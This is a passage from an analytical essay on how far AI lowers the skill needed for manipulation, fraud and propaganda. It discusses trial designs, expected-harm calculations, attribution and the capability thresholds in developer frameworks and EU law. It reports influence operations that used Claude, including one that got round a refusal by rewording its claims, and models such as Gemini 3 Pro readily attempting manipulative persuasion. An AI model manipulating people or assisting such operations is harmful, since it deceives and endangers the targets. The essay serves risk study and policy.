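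AI could lower the skill needed for cyberattacks without producing new techniques. For example, a teenager with no training might use an agent to break in through a flaw that the victim should have fixed a year ago. The NCSC's finding doesn't distinguish such newcomers from experienced criminals who are working faster. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

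Developers' records have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) classifies the techniques used by 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. Such records can show what attackers did with AI, but not what they would have managed without it.

AI is also becoming capable of more advanced cyberattacks. A week after its November finding, the NCSC published a new warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute has built, even though nobody had planted a flaw for them to find.

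### Where manipulation fits

Manipulation is more like cyberattack than biology in most of the ways that affect the minimum skill needed, but the comparison depends on whether the goal is money or political influence.

| | Biology | Cyberattack | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation needed | Novices often got less from 2025 models than the models could give | Plain prompts to a 2026 agent solved the test attacks | Plain prompts change opinions; nobody has tested them on large frauds |
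| Physical bottlenecks | Laboratory, materials and practised hands | Very few | None in the conversation itself; payment accounts or an audience for delivery |
| Feedback on success | Slow and hard to interpret | Usually immediate and clear | Clear for clicks and payments, poor for opinions |
| What success means | Completing every step | Gaining control of a system | Moving an average opinion, or getting a few of many targets to act |
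| Worst case | A pandemic | Failure of essential services | Ruined individuals; large political effects are possible but unproven |

The physical bottlenecks explain much of the gap between the results in biology and those in the other two fields. A model can write a ready-to-use scam message or attack program. In biology, a person still has to carry out the model's instructions, and may misread them or lack the skill to follow them.

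Feedback lets an unskilled person, or an agent acting alone, improve by trial and error. Attack software either opens the system or returns an error message, and the agent can try again within seconds. A novice in a laboratory may wait days to find out that something went wrong, and still not know which step caused it. Fraud is closer to cyberattack, because the fraudster can see whether the money arrived. A propagandist can count views but rarely learns whether anyone changed their mind, so a lone amateur could spend months repeating a message that doesn't work.

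The percentages also can't be compared directly, because the studies define success differently. If 5% of novices could make a dangerous virus, that would be an emergency. A fraudster who gets money from 5% of targets is doing very well but causing a familiar kind of harm, and a campaign that moves opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale may not change any votes. Biology trials also usually require every step to work, whereas a manipulator can fail with most people and still profit from the rest.

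Severity affects how much evidence a developer needs before acting. For a harm that could kill millions, even weak evidence that AI helps novices might justify strong safeguards. Manipulation is less likely to produce a single catastrophe, but it happens every day, so researchers can study its real outcomes, as biologists can't with biological attacks.

### The novice missing from manipulation studies

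Most manipulation studies have the AI persuade people itself instead of helping a novice do it, which is similar to testing a model alone on a biology exam.

Testing AI without a novice operating it could overstate how much AI helps. In the British contest with expert persuaders, AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than randomly recruited laypeople did. A layperson who passed on every AI reply unchanged might gain nearly all of that advantage. But Zhang and colleagues' novices often did worse than the models they were using, and the same could happen to amateur manipulators.

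There are reasons to expect a smaller loss in manipulation. A novice in biology has to judge whether technical advice is right, while a manipulator can connect the model directly to the target and let it carry on the conversation. The model also gets information from the target's replies, which the user doesn't have to understand or pass on. The RAND results show how much it can matter whether the user has to carry out the model's advice. Novices struggled to act on a chatbot's advice, but the later agent could do the work itself. A manipulator might even add something the model lacks, such as knowledge of a particular family.

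### A trial of manipulation uplift

A trial could fill this gap by recruiting novice persuaders and a separate group of targets who have agreed in advance to take part in research that involves deception. The persuaders should have no experience in sales, campaigning, fraud or machine learning, and the researchers should record how often they already use AI. Random assignment to four of the following arms would separate the effect of AI from the effect of knowing how to use it.

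| Arm | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Novice with a search engine, published guides and old message templates | What a beginner can do without AI |
| Novice with a chatbot, writing their own prompts | Uplift, by comparison with the search-engine arm |
| Novice with a chatbot and a prompt written by an expert | How much a beginner loses by not knowing what to ask for |
| Model alone, with the same expert prompt | Whether the novice improves or weakens the model's performance |
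| Experienced persuader with a chatbot, writing their own prompts | How much expertise still adds |

The fifth arm needs different people, so its comparison with the novices would not be randomised. The researchers could improve the comparison by also giving some experienced persuaders only a search engine. If AI helped novices much more than experts, the gap between their results would narrow. If both gained equally, achieving a given result would take less skill, but experts would keep the same advantage.

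Researchers should choose the control group carefully, because many search engines now display AI answers. Active Site blocked these answers, which is the right approach for measuring AI's total effect. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may also want to compare it with an older open-weight model that anyone can already download. Researchers should report the two comparisons separately.

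One task would be to change a target's opinion on a policy issue, so that the results could be compared with those of existing experiments. Another would be to get the target to make a small but real decision against their own interests, such as putting a study bonus into the worse of two investments. A third would test delivery by requiring the persuader to get a reply before any persuasion could begin. Targets would agree to receive occasional test messages over several weeks, but they would not know when the messages would arrive and could ignore them as they would any others.

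The main outcome should be the share of all targets who make the harmful choice, including those who never reply. Counting only people who stay in the conversation would bring back the weakness of the survey experiments. Researchers should also record:

- how often the model attempts the task, and how many tries a novice needs after a refusal
- how far opinions move, and how much of the change remains a month later
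- how many manipulative tactics the messages contain
- how much time and money each success takes
- how often targets become suspicious

They should report each effect both as a ratio and in percentage points.

The sample size calculation has to account for the number of persuaders as well as the number of conversations, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Suppose 100 novices in each arm talk to 20 targets each, for 2,000 conversations per arm. If 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between persuaders, the standard correction divides the sample by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,026 independent conversations per arm. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points between two arms. That is well below AI's 8.2-point lead over laypeople, so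 the trial could detect a fairly modest uplift in opinion change. Rare outcomes, such as replies to unexpected messages, would need many more targets.

Researchers can't ethically test some of the most important harms, such as by letting novices take someone's savings, recruit for a violent group or threaten a teenager. They should exclude people who are especially vulnerable to fraud, limit any loss to money the study provides, and repay it afterwards. A reviewer should check messages before they reach a target and stop any conversation that becomes threatening or distressing. At the end, researchers should explain the study fully to everyone and correct any false claims. Such corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments, at least when they came within minutes.

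The persuaders also need protection, because some may feel guilty about deceiving a stranger and others may discover that they are good at it. Researchers could give them fictional goals, avoid teaching them complete scams, and share the most effective prompts only with other safety researchers. These precautions would make the trial less realistic, and targets who expect deception may be harder to fool. The trial could still show whether AI helps a beginner take a small sum, but evidence on large frauds would have to come from police records, victims and people who have worked for criminal groups.

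Finally, the researchers would need to keep the same version of the model throughout the trial and repeat it when much stronger models appear. The RAND trial became outdated within months because agents replaced chatbots. A smaller repeat could focus on novices using a chatbot and on the model working alone, since the abilities of people without AI are unlikely to change as quickly.

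## How a low skill floor changes the expected harm

Even a perfect uplift trial would measure only part of the risk. If AI makes beginners ten times as likely to succeed, the harm still depends on how many try, how often they try and how much damage each success does.

### A formula for expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the annual cost of nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying four quantities. Applied to manipulation, with a separate calculation for each level of skill, the formula is:

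expected harm = the sum, over all groups of actors, of (number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success)

To find out how much harm AI adds, analysts calculate this sum with and without AI and take the difference.

A low skill floor directly raises the chance that people with little expertise succeed. It may also change the other three terms indirectly. More people may try manipulation once they hear that beginners can succeed, and people who already do it may try more often because each attempt takes less work. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a shorter account of the same method, explains that counting actors and attempts separately distinguishes these two effects.

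Average harm per success could rise or fall. A beginner with a chatbot might attempt a larger fraud than before, but newcomers may also lower the average by pursuing small sums. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that AI reduces the skill and labour a cyberattack needs but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were once barely worth attacking become attractive. In that case, total harm grows even though the average success does less harm.

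Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones. Of their nine scenarios, amateur phishing gained the most from the AI available in late 2025. The number of attempts per actor was never the main reason harm increased, partly because attackers who try more often need more infrastructure and are easier to catch.

These results are only illustrative. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five imaginary experts, estimated AI's effect in the others. For the scenario that both estimated, the humans' estimates of the increase in harm were much larger than Claude's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

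A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objects that multiplying uncertain estimates in this way is much less informative than asking experts directly about the overall risk. That may be true of forecasts, but the formula also helps check arguments, because anyone who claims that a low skill floor is dangerous has to specify which term the floor changes and by how much.

Because the formula uses averages, it underestimates harm if the novices who make the most attempts are also the most likely to succeed. Suppose one novice makes 99 attempts with a 10% chance of success each, and another makes a single attempt with no chance. Together they can expect 9.9 successes. Their averages are 50 attempts and a 5% chance, so the formula gives only 5 successes (2 × 50 × 5%).

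### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 experts, 10,000 people with intermediate skill and 1,000,000 novices each make one attempt at manipulation. AI helps all three groups, but novices by far the most. Experts choose valuable targets, so each of their successes does 10,000 units of harm, compared with 100 for intermediates and 1 for novices. Each cell with an arrow gives the figure without AI, then with it.

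| Group | Chance of success | Successes | Harm per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% → 60% | 50 → 60 | 10,000 | 500,000 → 600,000 |
| Intermediates | 10% → 30% | 1,000 → 3,000 | 100 | 100,000 → 300,000 |
| Novices | 0.1% → 10% | 1,000 → 100,000 | 1 | 1,000 → 100,000 |
| All groups | | 2,050 → 103,060 | | 601,000 → 1,000,000 |

The number of successes rises about fiftyfold, and novices account for 97% of them. But total harm rises by two-thirds. Half of that increase comes from intermediates, whose success rate only tripled. The rest is split about equally between novices, who have 99,000 extra successes, and experts, who have ten.

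The 10% success rate assumes that AI helps novices with delivery as well as with writing and persuasion. Suppose instead that most of them can't find targets or collect the money, so only 1% succeed. (The rate without AI stays at 0.1%, since it already reflects those difficulties.)

| With AI | 10% of novices succeed | 1% of novices succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, all groups | 103,060 | 13,060 |
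| Total harm | 1,000,000 | 910,000 |
| Experts' share of the increase in harm | 25% | 32% |
| Intermediates' share | 50% | 65% |
| Novices' share | 25% | 3% |

Poor delivery prevents 87% of the successes but only 9% of the harm. Someone who counted incidents would think the problem had nearly disappeared.

### Are novices the main concern?

A low skill floor doesn't necessarily make novices the main concern. In the example, AI makes novices a hundred times as likely to succeed, yet they cause at most a quarter of the additional harm. Intermediates matter more because they already know how to find worthwhile targets, and AI supplies some of what they lack. In manipulation, an intermediate might be a small-time fraudster who speaks only one language, or a marketing agency that has never run a political campaign.

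*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models a similar possibility for cyberattacks, in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite-level attack code. Worms, which are programs that spread themselves between computers, would then plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional damage a year. That estimate depends on a pilot survey and doesn't compare moderately skilled attackers with novices.

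The example's conclusion is also sensitive to its assumptions. Novices would add about as much harm as intermediates if each novice success did 2 units of harm instead of 1, if AI attracted another million novices, or if each novice tried twice. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about real manipulators. Nobody knows how many people would try fraud if it became easy, or how much the average beginner would steal.

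A bank's fraud team has to deal with every case, so 100,000 small frauds may need more staff than 60 large ones, while an AI developer choosing safeguards may care more about total harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that the decisive question for cyberattacks is whether safeguards reduce access for the kinds of attacker who cause most of the expected harm. A safeguard that stopped every novice in the example but no one else would prevent 97% of successes but only 10% of the harm.

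### Does a low floor make manipulation a catastrophic risk?

A large total doesn't amount to a catastrophe either. In the example, AI doesn't make any individual success more harmful, and the worst one still causes 10,000 units of harm. Anterola and colleagues draw this distinction when they compare their estimates of annual harm with California's AI safety law, which defines a catastrophe partly as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Americans lose more than that to fraud every month, but across a huge number of separate crimes.

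A low skill floor is more alarming when a single success can do enormous harm. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a modest increase in the number of people able to make a dangerous virus could cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, even though the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would be only 1%. Manipulation would be comparable only if individual successes did extreme harm, or if many small successes together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

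*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" scenario, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. For example, widespread fraud and fake news might leave people unwilling to believe a genuine warning about an epidemic. The harm formula doesn't account for this because it adds up successes as though each had no effect on the others. But the scenario is a hypothesis, and it doesn't establish how much manipulation a society could withstand.

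### Why the harm might be extreme

Manipulation could do serious damage without changing many minds. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studied 11 false stories that the Russian group Storm-1516 spread about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy. Most accused him or his wife of extravagant purchases, such as a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

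Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could measure that story's reach by counting posts that contained both names. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill argues that this kind of reach can be as powerful as persuasion, because politicians may act on what they think the public believes.

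The count measures attention, since it includes any post with the word "Cartier", even one that mocks or debunks the story. The operation also relied on social media influencers, whom a novice with a chatbot doesn't have, to spread its stories. The operation is therefore better evidence that organised propaganda can change what people discuss than that a low skill floor will produce more propaganda.

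Harm per success could also be very high when the target is powerful or vulnerable. Anthropic's report contains several attempts at this:

- An operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.
- People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts inside Iran.
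- A Russian operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

Misleading one minister or general could matter more than misleading a million voters, and a false accusation could get someone killed. But Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached the intended people. All three operations also had organisations behind them. A beginner might be able to copy the impersonation, but would still need access to the activist's account and contacts.

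Such targeting might be more effective if it continues over time. The people who impersonated the activist also used an AI agent that kept long-term instruction files and could produce material without someone directing each session. An agent like that could keep returning to the same person for a year.

Radicalisation is the hardest possibility to rule out, because a tiny success rate could be disastrous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 50,000 people who talked to an extremist chatbot committed an attack as a result. In an experiment with 5,000 participants, there would be about a 90% chance of no attacks, but a chatbot that talked to a million people would cause about 20. Ordinary persuasion experiments therefore can't show whether this risk is real or negligible. To cause that many attacks, though, an extremist would still have to get a million people to talk to the chatbot.

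In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts placed false information among the five AI risks, out of 24, with the most severe expected harms over the next five years. That category may include chatbot errors as well as deliberate manipulation, so the survey only indirectly supports the view that manipulation will cause severe harm.

### Why the harm might stay limited

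In politics, manipulators often work against each other. If two parties use equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of their effect may cancel out, although each party has manipulated people. One commercial operation in Anthropic's report rewrote the same news stories with opposite slants for different audiences. The formula would count every person it persuaded in either direction as a success.

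Competing messages can cancel each other out in an election, which is a good reason to doubt that easy persuasion will decide the result. They are no reason to expect fewer scams, because a second fraudster doesn't undo the first one's theft.

People can also adapt to AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 participants in which short warnings made AI significantly less persuasive. In the larger experiment, a general warning reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 1.8 points on a scale that combined opinions with a decision about donating money. Governments or schools could give such warnings cheaply, but the reduction is modest.

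*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling the chatbot as AI made no difference, so laws that require only this label may not protect anyone. A manipulator won't disclose an intent to persuade, so somebody else would have to warn people.

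Even explicitly warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may not always make it less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which AI argued against conspiracy theories. Belief still fell by 9.1 points among people who received this warning, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. Perhaps people discount one-sided political arguments once they know the purpose, but still accept facts that contradict a conspiracy theory. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments used different subjects and methods.

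The same experiments show that a low skill floor can also help defenders. When the AI wasn't told to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points. A worried daughter or a forum moderator could use a chatbot this way without any training in debunking. But defenders also have a delivery problem, because they first have to get the person to talk to the chatbot.

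The difficulty of getting attention limits attackers more severely, as the small effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion suggested. In Anthropic's influence cases, most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement. The commercial operation with the opposing slants published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic identified got little visible response. However, Anthropic stopped several operations early, and these might have found an audience if they had continued.

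The evidence supports more concern about the total harm from fraud than about a political catastrophe. Each fraud succeeds or fails separately, and competing frauds don't cancel out. A political catastrophe would require a large audience, a very well-chosen target or a way for small harms to build on each other, and a low skill floor doesn't provide any of these by itself.

### When skill no longer identifies the attacker

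A low floor also makes it harder to work out who is behind an attack. According to CyberScoop, investigators used to associate crude intrusions with amateurs or petty criminals and sophisticated ones with governments. In propaganda, clumsy translation suggested a foreign operator, and thousands of polished articles suggested a large staff.

To see how AI weakens these clues, suppose that governments run one in ten campaigns and amateurs run the rest. Before AI, 90% of government campaigns look professional, but only 5% of amateur ones do. A professional-looking campaign then has a 67% chance of being a government's (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045)). If AI lets 80% of amateur campaigns look professional, that chance falls to 11% (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72)), barely above the 10% chance for any campaign. These numbers are invented too, but a professional look becomes weak evidence of a government campaign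 whenever amateurs are nearly as likely as governments to produce polished work.

Anthropic found a similar pattern among the 832 banned accounts it studied. The least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. The software users built around the model to connect the stages of an attack was a better sign of which users were more dangerous. That sign may also become less useful, since anyone can now download ready-made attack frameworks.

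One operation in Bangladesh shows how the mistake could happen with propaganda. Its output included at least 1,500 headlines and 300 detailed false stories supporting the Awami League party, as well as image prompts and a script that scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. Anthropic traced the operation to one person using 29 accounts and found no evidence that the party had directed or paid for the work. An investigator might reasonably have suspected a party's media department or a foreign government instead.

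Investigators can also mistake a state's operation for the work of amateurs, because governments can hire a marketing firm or publish through outlets that appear independent. Officials may then close a few accounts and leave the organisation behind them intact. If they instead mistake an amateur for a foreign state, they may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

Investigators can still attribute campaigns, but they depend more on money, infrastructure and the operators' carelessness. Anthropic connected the 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency partly because the sites all shared infrastructure. Several had also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Iranian propagandists hid their locations with VPNs, then repeatedly told Claude where they worked. An AI company can see such conversations, but investigators with only the published articles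 can't.

If analysts can't tell novices from experts, they can't reliably estimate the inputs to the harm formula, such as how many people are in each group and how often each group succeeds. A rise in polished scams, like the recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, could come from newcomers or from experienced criminals working faster.

### Why the skill ceiling still matters

If a government or a large company becomes slightly better at manipulation, that could add more harm than many new amateurs would. In the worked example, a one-fifth rise in the experts' success rate added as much harm as a hundredfold improvement among a million novices.

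Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reports that the United States wants AI that can generate propaganda for campaigns overseas, and the leaked GoLaxy documents describe comparable Chinese ambitions. These are only plans, but governments can combine AI with resources that a prompt can't provide, including intelligence files, broadcasters and staff who work on the same target for years.

In Anthropic's report, the propaganda that reached the most real people went out through state media, including radio and global television. Employees and contractors of Russian outlets used Claude to write headlines, scripts and articles, and at least some of it was broadcast. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, earlier Russian campaigns also preferred trusted channels, recruiting unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and secretly paying popular American influencers in 2024.

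A company that controls a chatbot, search engine or social network has even more direct access. It can change the instructions behind millions of conversations at once. It can also test different versions on its own users, which could reveal improvements far too small for an amateur to notice and let the company build on them. If it won over 1% of 10 million voters, it would gain 100,000 votes.

Such a company also has more to lose. Employees might leak the instructions, or researchers might find the bias by testing the chatbot. These risks probably deter companies more from open favouritism than from small changes to which facts a chatbot mentions first. Keeping beginners from misusing a model would not prevent this kind of bias, because the company writes the model's instructions itself.

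## Capability thresholds for manipulation in developer frameworks and law

Most large developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for them before release, because they can't work out the expected harm from every possible user each time they finish a model. A model that reaches a threshold may need stronger safeguards, better protection for its parameters or a later release.

To set the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the minimum abilities a model would need for each, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels". Below these levels it sets alert thresholds, which prompt a closer look while there is still time to prepare. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, the company has to produce a safety case before releasing it externally.

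### Thresholds built around a weak attacker

Thresholds for biology usually describe an attacker who is short of skill or money. Google's threshold is met when a model helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" level at meaningful help for novices with a basic relevant background, compared with the tools available in 2021. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs security controls and, if OpenAI releases it, safeguards against misuse.

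This form suits biology because one of the main reasons the harm is rare is that few people have the expertise to cause it. A novice who could complete every step might kill a great many people, so describing the attacker is almost enough to describe the danger.

Cyber thresholds refer to skill less directly, and Google's doesn't mention a type of attacker. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, asked experts what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of that cost AI could remove. Much of the cost of a sophisticated attack is skilled labour, so the estimate partly measures the skill floor.

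If a developer copied the biology wording and set a threshold at "gives a novice meaningful help in changing people's beliefs", nearly every chatbot would cross that threshold, since even a small model with a short prompt can change opinions. The results in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) show the same difficulty. The lab sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of risk, and put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

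A threshold that nearly every model exceeds can still justify a rule that applies to everyone. But developers can't use it to identify which new models need extra caution, and it can't serve as an early warning because models crossed it years ago.

The copied wording also leaves out the severity of the harm. A novice who can change a stranger's opinion of rail policy hasn't necessarily harmed anyone, so a threshold for manipulation has to specify the effect as well as the attacker.

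### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people. The change must also be reasonably likely to add expected harm on a severe scale.

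This definition avoids a threshold that everything passes, because persuading people isn't enough to meet it. But it contains no numbers, so "substantially" could mean a shift of 10 points or 40. It also doesn't mention the attacker, so a model that manipulates people after a one-sentence request and a model that needs a team of engineers to do so could both reach the threshold, although far more people could misuse the first. The reference to interactions also seems to exclude fake recordings and planted articles, which people see without talking to a model.

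Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. For models that reach it, the company recommends the same protection against theft as for its biology and cyber thresholds. It argues against more expensive protection because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. The limited success of most known influence operations supports that view, though the harm is probably not slow for a person who loses their savings.

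The April version also created a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and the risk that a model might escape human control, but not manipulation. The gap is odd, since many small frauds could easily add up to harm that is significant but not severe. Google says it may add lower tiers for other risks later.

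*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. This matters particularly for manipulation, because outsiders have no number to check Google's decision against.

### How Google tested Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

When Google introduced the threshold, a company representative told Axios that it had developed new tests for it, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google used them on Gemini 3 Pro that November. Of 610 people in Britain, 189 read flashcards and 421 talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Akbulut and colleagues later used the same measures of opinion, petition signing and donations in their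 larger policy studies.

Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. Neither model was significantly better than the other, and Google DeepMind concluded that the results were far below an alert threshold.

The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that the newer one is no more dangerous. If half of the 421 people talked to each model, and about half of them normally change their minds, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A new model could therefore be noticeably better at manipulation than the last and still show "no significant uplift". Google could miss several such improvements in a row if it compared each model only with the one before.

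Google also measured propensity and found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when only supposed to help someone decide. This result mattered little for the threshold, since the framework focuses on outcome harm and Google relies mainly on efficacy to judge misuse. The focus on efficacy is reasonable because, in the larger studies, naming manipulative tactics greatly increased their use but had little effect on decisions. However, it also means a model could become steadily more manipulative without getting closer to the threshold.

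Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. But Kowal and colleagues found that the model tried to persuade people on about 90% of clearly harmful topics. The testers may have defined "harmful" more strictly or used different kinds of request. The kind of request made a large difference to GPT-4o's refusals. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result from a very large test with poorly chosen prompts or criteria.

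Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro and more than it gives to either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. These pages include separate parts on threat models, elicitation and independent testing. But the report's tests of how well safeguards resist misuse cover only cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, so Google has published less about how hard it is to get Gemini to manipulate people than about whether it can.

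Some of the most worrying uses are also still hard to assess. King writes that Google is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs and plans to study audio, video, images and agents. Until it does, a model could pass a text-based test and still be very good at imitating a relative on the phone.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. In the first version, published in late 2023, it had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". OpenAI said it would instead deal with the risk through its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

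The new version of OpenAI's framework tracks a capability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Persuasion is a plausible risk, and researchers can measure it better than most biological risks. But even Americans' total reported fraud losses in a year are well below what OpenAI defines as severe. Con artists and propagandists also existed long before chatbots, and much of AI's effect on political opinions fades within months. Judged by these conditions, OpenAI's decision is reasonable.

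Requiring a harm to be immediate or irreversible almost rules out damage that accumulates, such as a gradual loss of trust in genuine warnings. The conditions also suit threats from a few attackers who each do enormous damage. Manipulation more often involves many attackers who each do a little, so it can fail the severity test even if the total harm keeps growing.

Dropping the category also removed a commitment to measure persuasion before release and act on the result. Usage rules and investigations mostly take effect after people have started using the model. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. It also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was pleased with the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests could show how much more persuasive fine-tuning makes a model, which can't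 be learned from testing the ordinary version alone.

The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is how its later models behaved. GPT-5.1, in Kowal and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5.2, in the conspiracy experiments, were both much less likely to attempt persuasion than Gemini 3 Pro, even though Google had a threshold for manipulation. A company's framework is therefore a poor guide to how easily a beginner can misuse its models. These results don't show that thresholds are counterproductive, since Google's would not require better refusals until a model reached it.

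### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it considered the capability too poorly understood for a firm commitment. Its published work on manipulation relies instead on usage rules, tests of election-related requests and account monitoring.

This is defensible. A threshold based on a poor measurement could lead a company to delay a harmless model or feel safe about a dangerous one, whereas anyone can understand a test of whether a model declines harmful election requests. Anthropic's monitoring has also found influence operations that no laboratory test would have revealed.

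But a company without a threshold can still decide what counts as too much after it has seen the results. Good results on election requests also don't show how a model handles deception on other subjects, as the conspiracy experiments made clear. The argument that persuasion was too poorly understood has also weakened, because experiments with tens of thousands of people have since measured it in some detail. It is still uncertain how those measurements relate to severe harm, so the policy remains defensible, but the uncertainty is now mostly about delivery.

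### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, restricts manipulation regardless of what companies put in their frameworks. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits systems that harmfully exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

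Verdict calls this a ban on "behaviour manipulation tools", which makes it sound broader than it is. A companion app that frightened lonely users into handing over their savings would probably break the law, but a political chatbot that moved voters by 10 points with selective facts probably wouldn't, because significant harm would be hard to prove.

Article 5 has no capability threshold, so it applies to crude systems as well as advanced ones, which suits a harm that requires little skill. But the law is most useful against businesses that regulators can find and penalize. Fraudsters who already break laws against theft are unlikely to obey it.

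The Act also regulates the most advanced general-purpose models, on the grounds that they may pose "systemic risks". Since August 2025, developers have had to assess and reduce these risks. For models already on the market at that time, the deadline is August 2027. Since August 2026, the Act's timetable has allowed the European Commission to fine companies that don't comply.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code in *AI Act Documents* as a voluntary way to comply with the law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must show that it meets them in another way.

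The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, are CBRN threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code explicitly mentions lowering barriers for malicious actors when it describes CBRN threats and cyberattacks, but not when it defines harmful manipulation. That definition concentrates on attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers, especially when people can't easily detect the influence. It doesn't cover an amateur who cheats one pensioner, though it might cover a model that helps thousands of amateurs do so.

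The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires companies to define measurable risk levels for each of the four risks, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI therefore has to set such a level for manipulation in Europe, even though it has dropped persuasion from its own framework. A company can't meet this requirement with a level that every chatbot passed in 2024, but it chooses the level itself and could set it so high that no model is likely to reach it for years.

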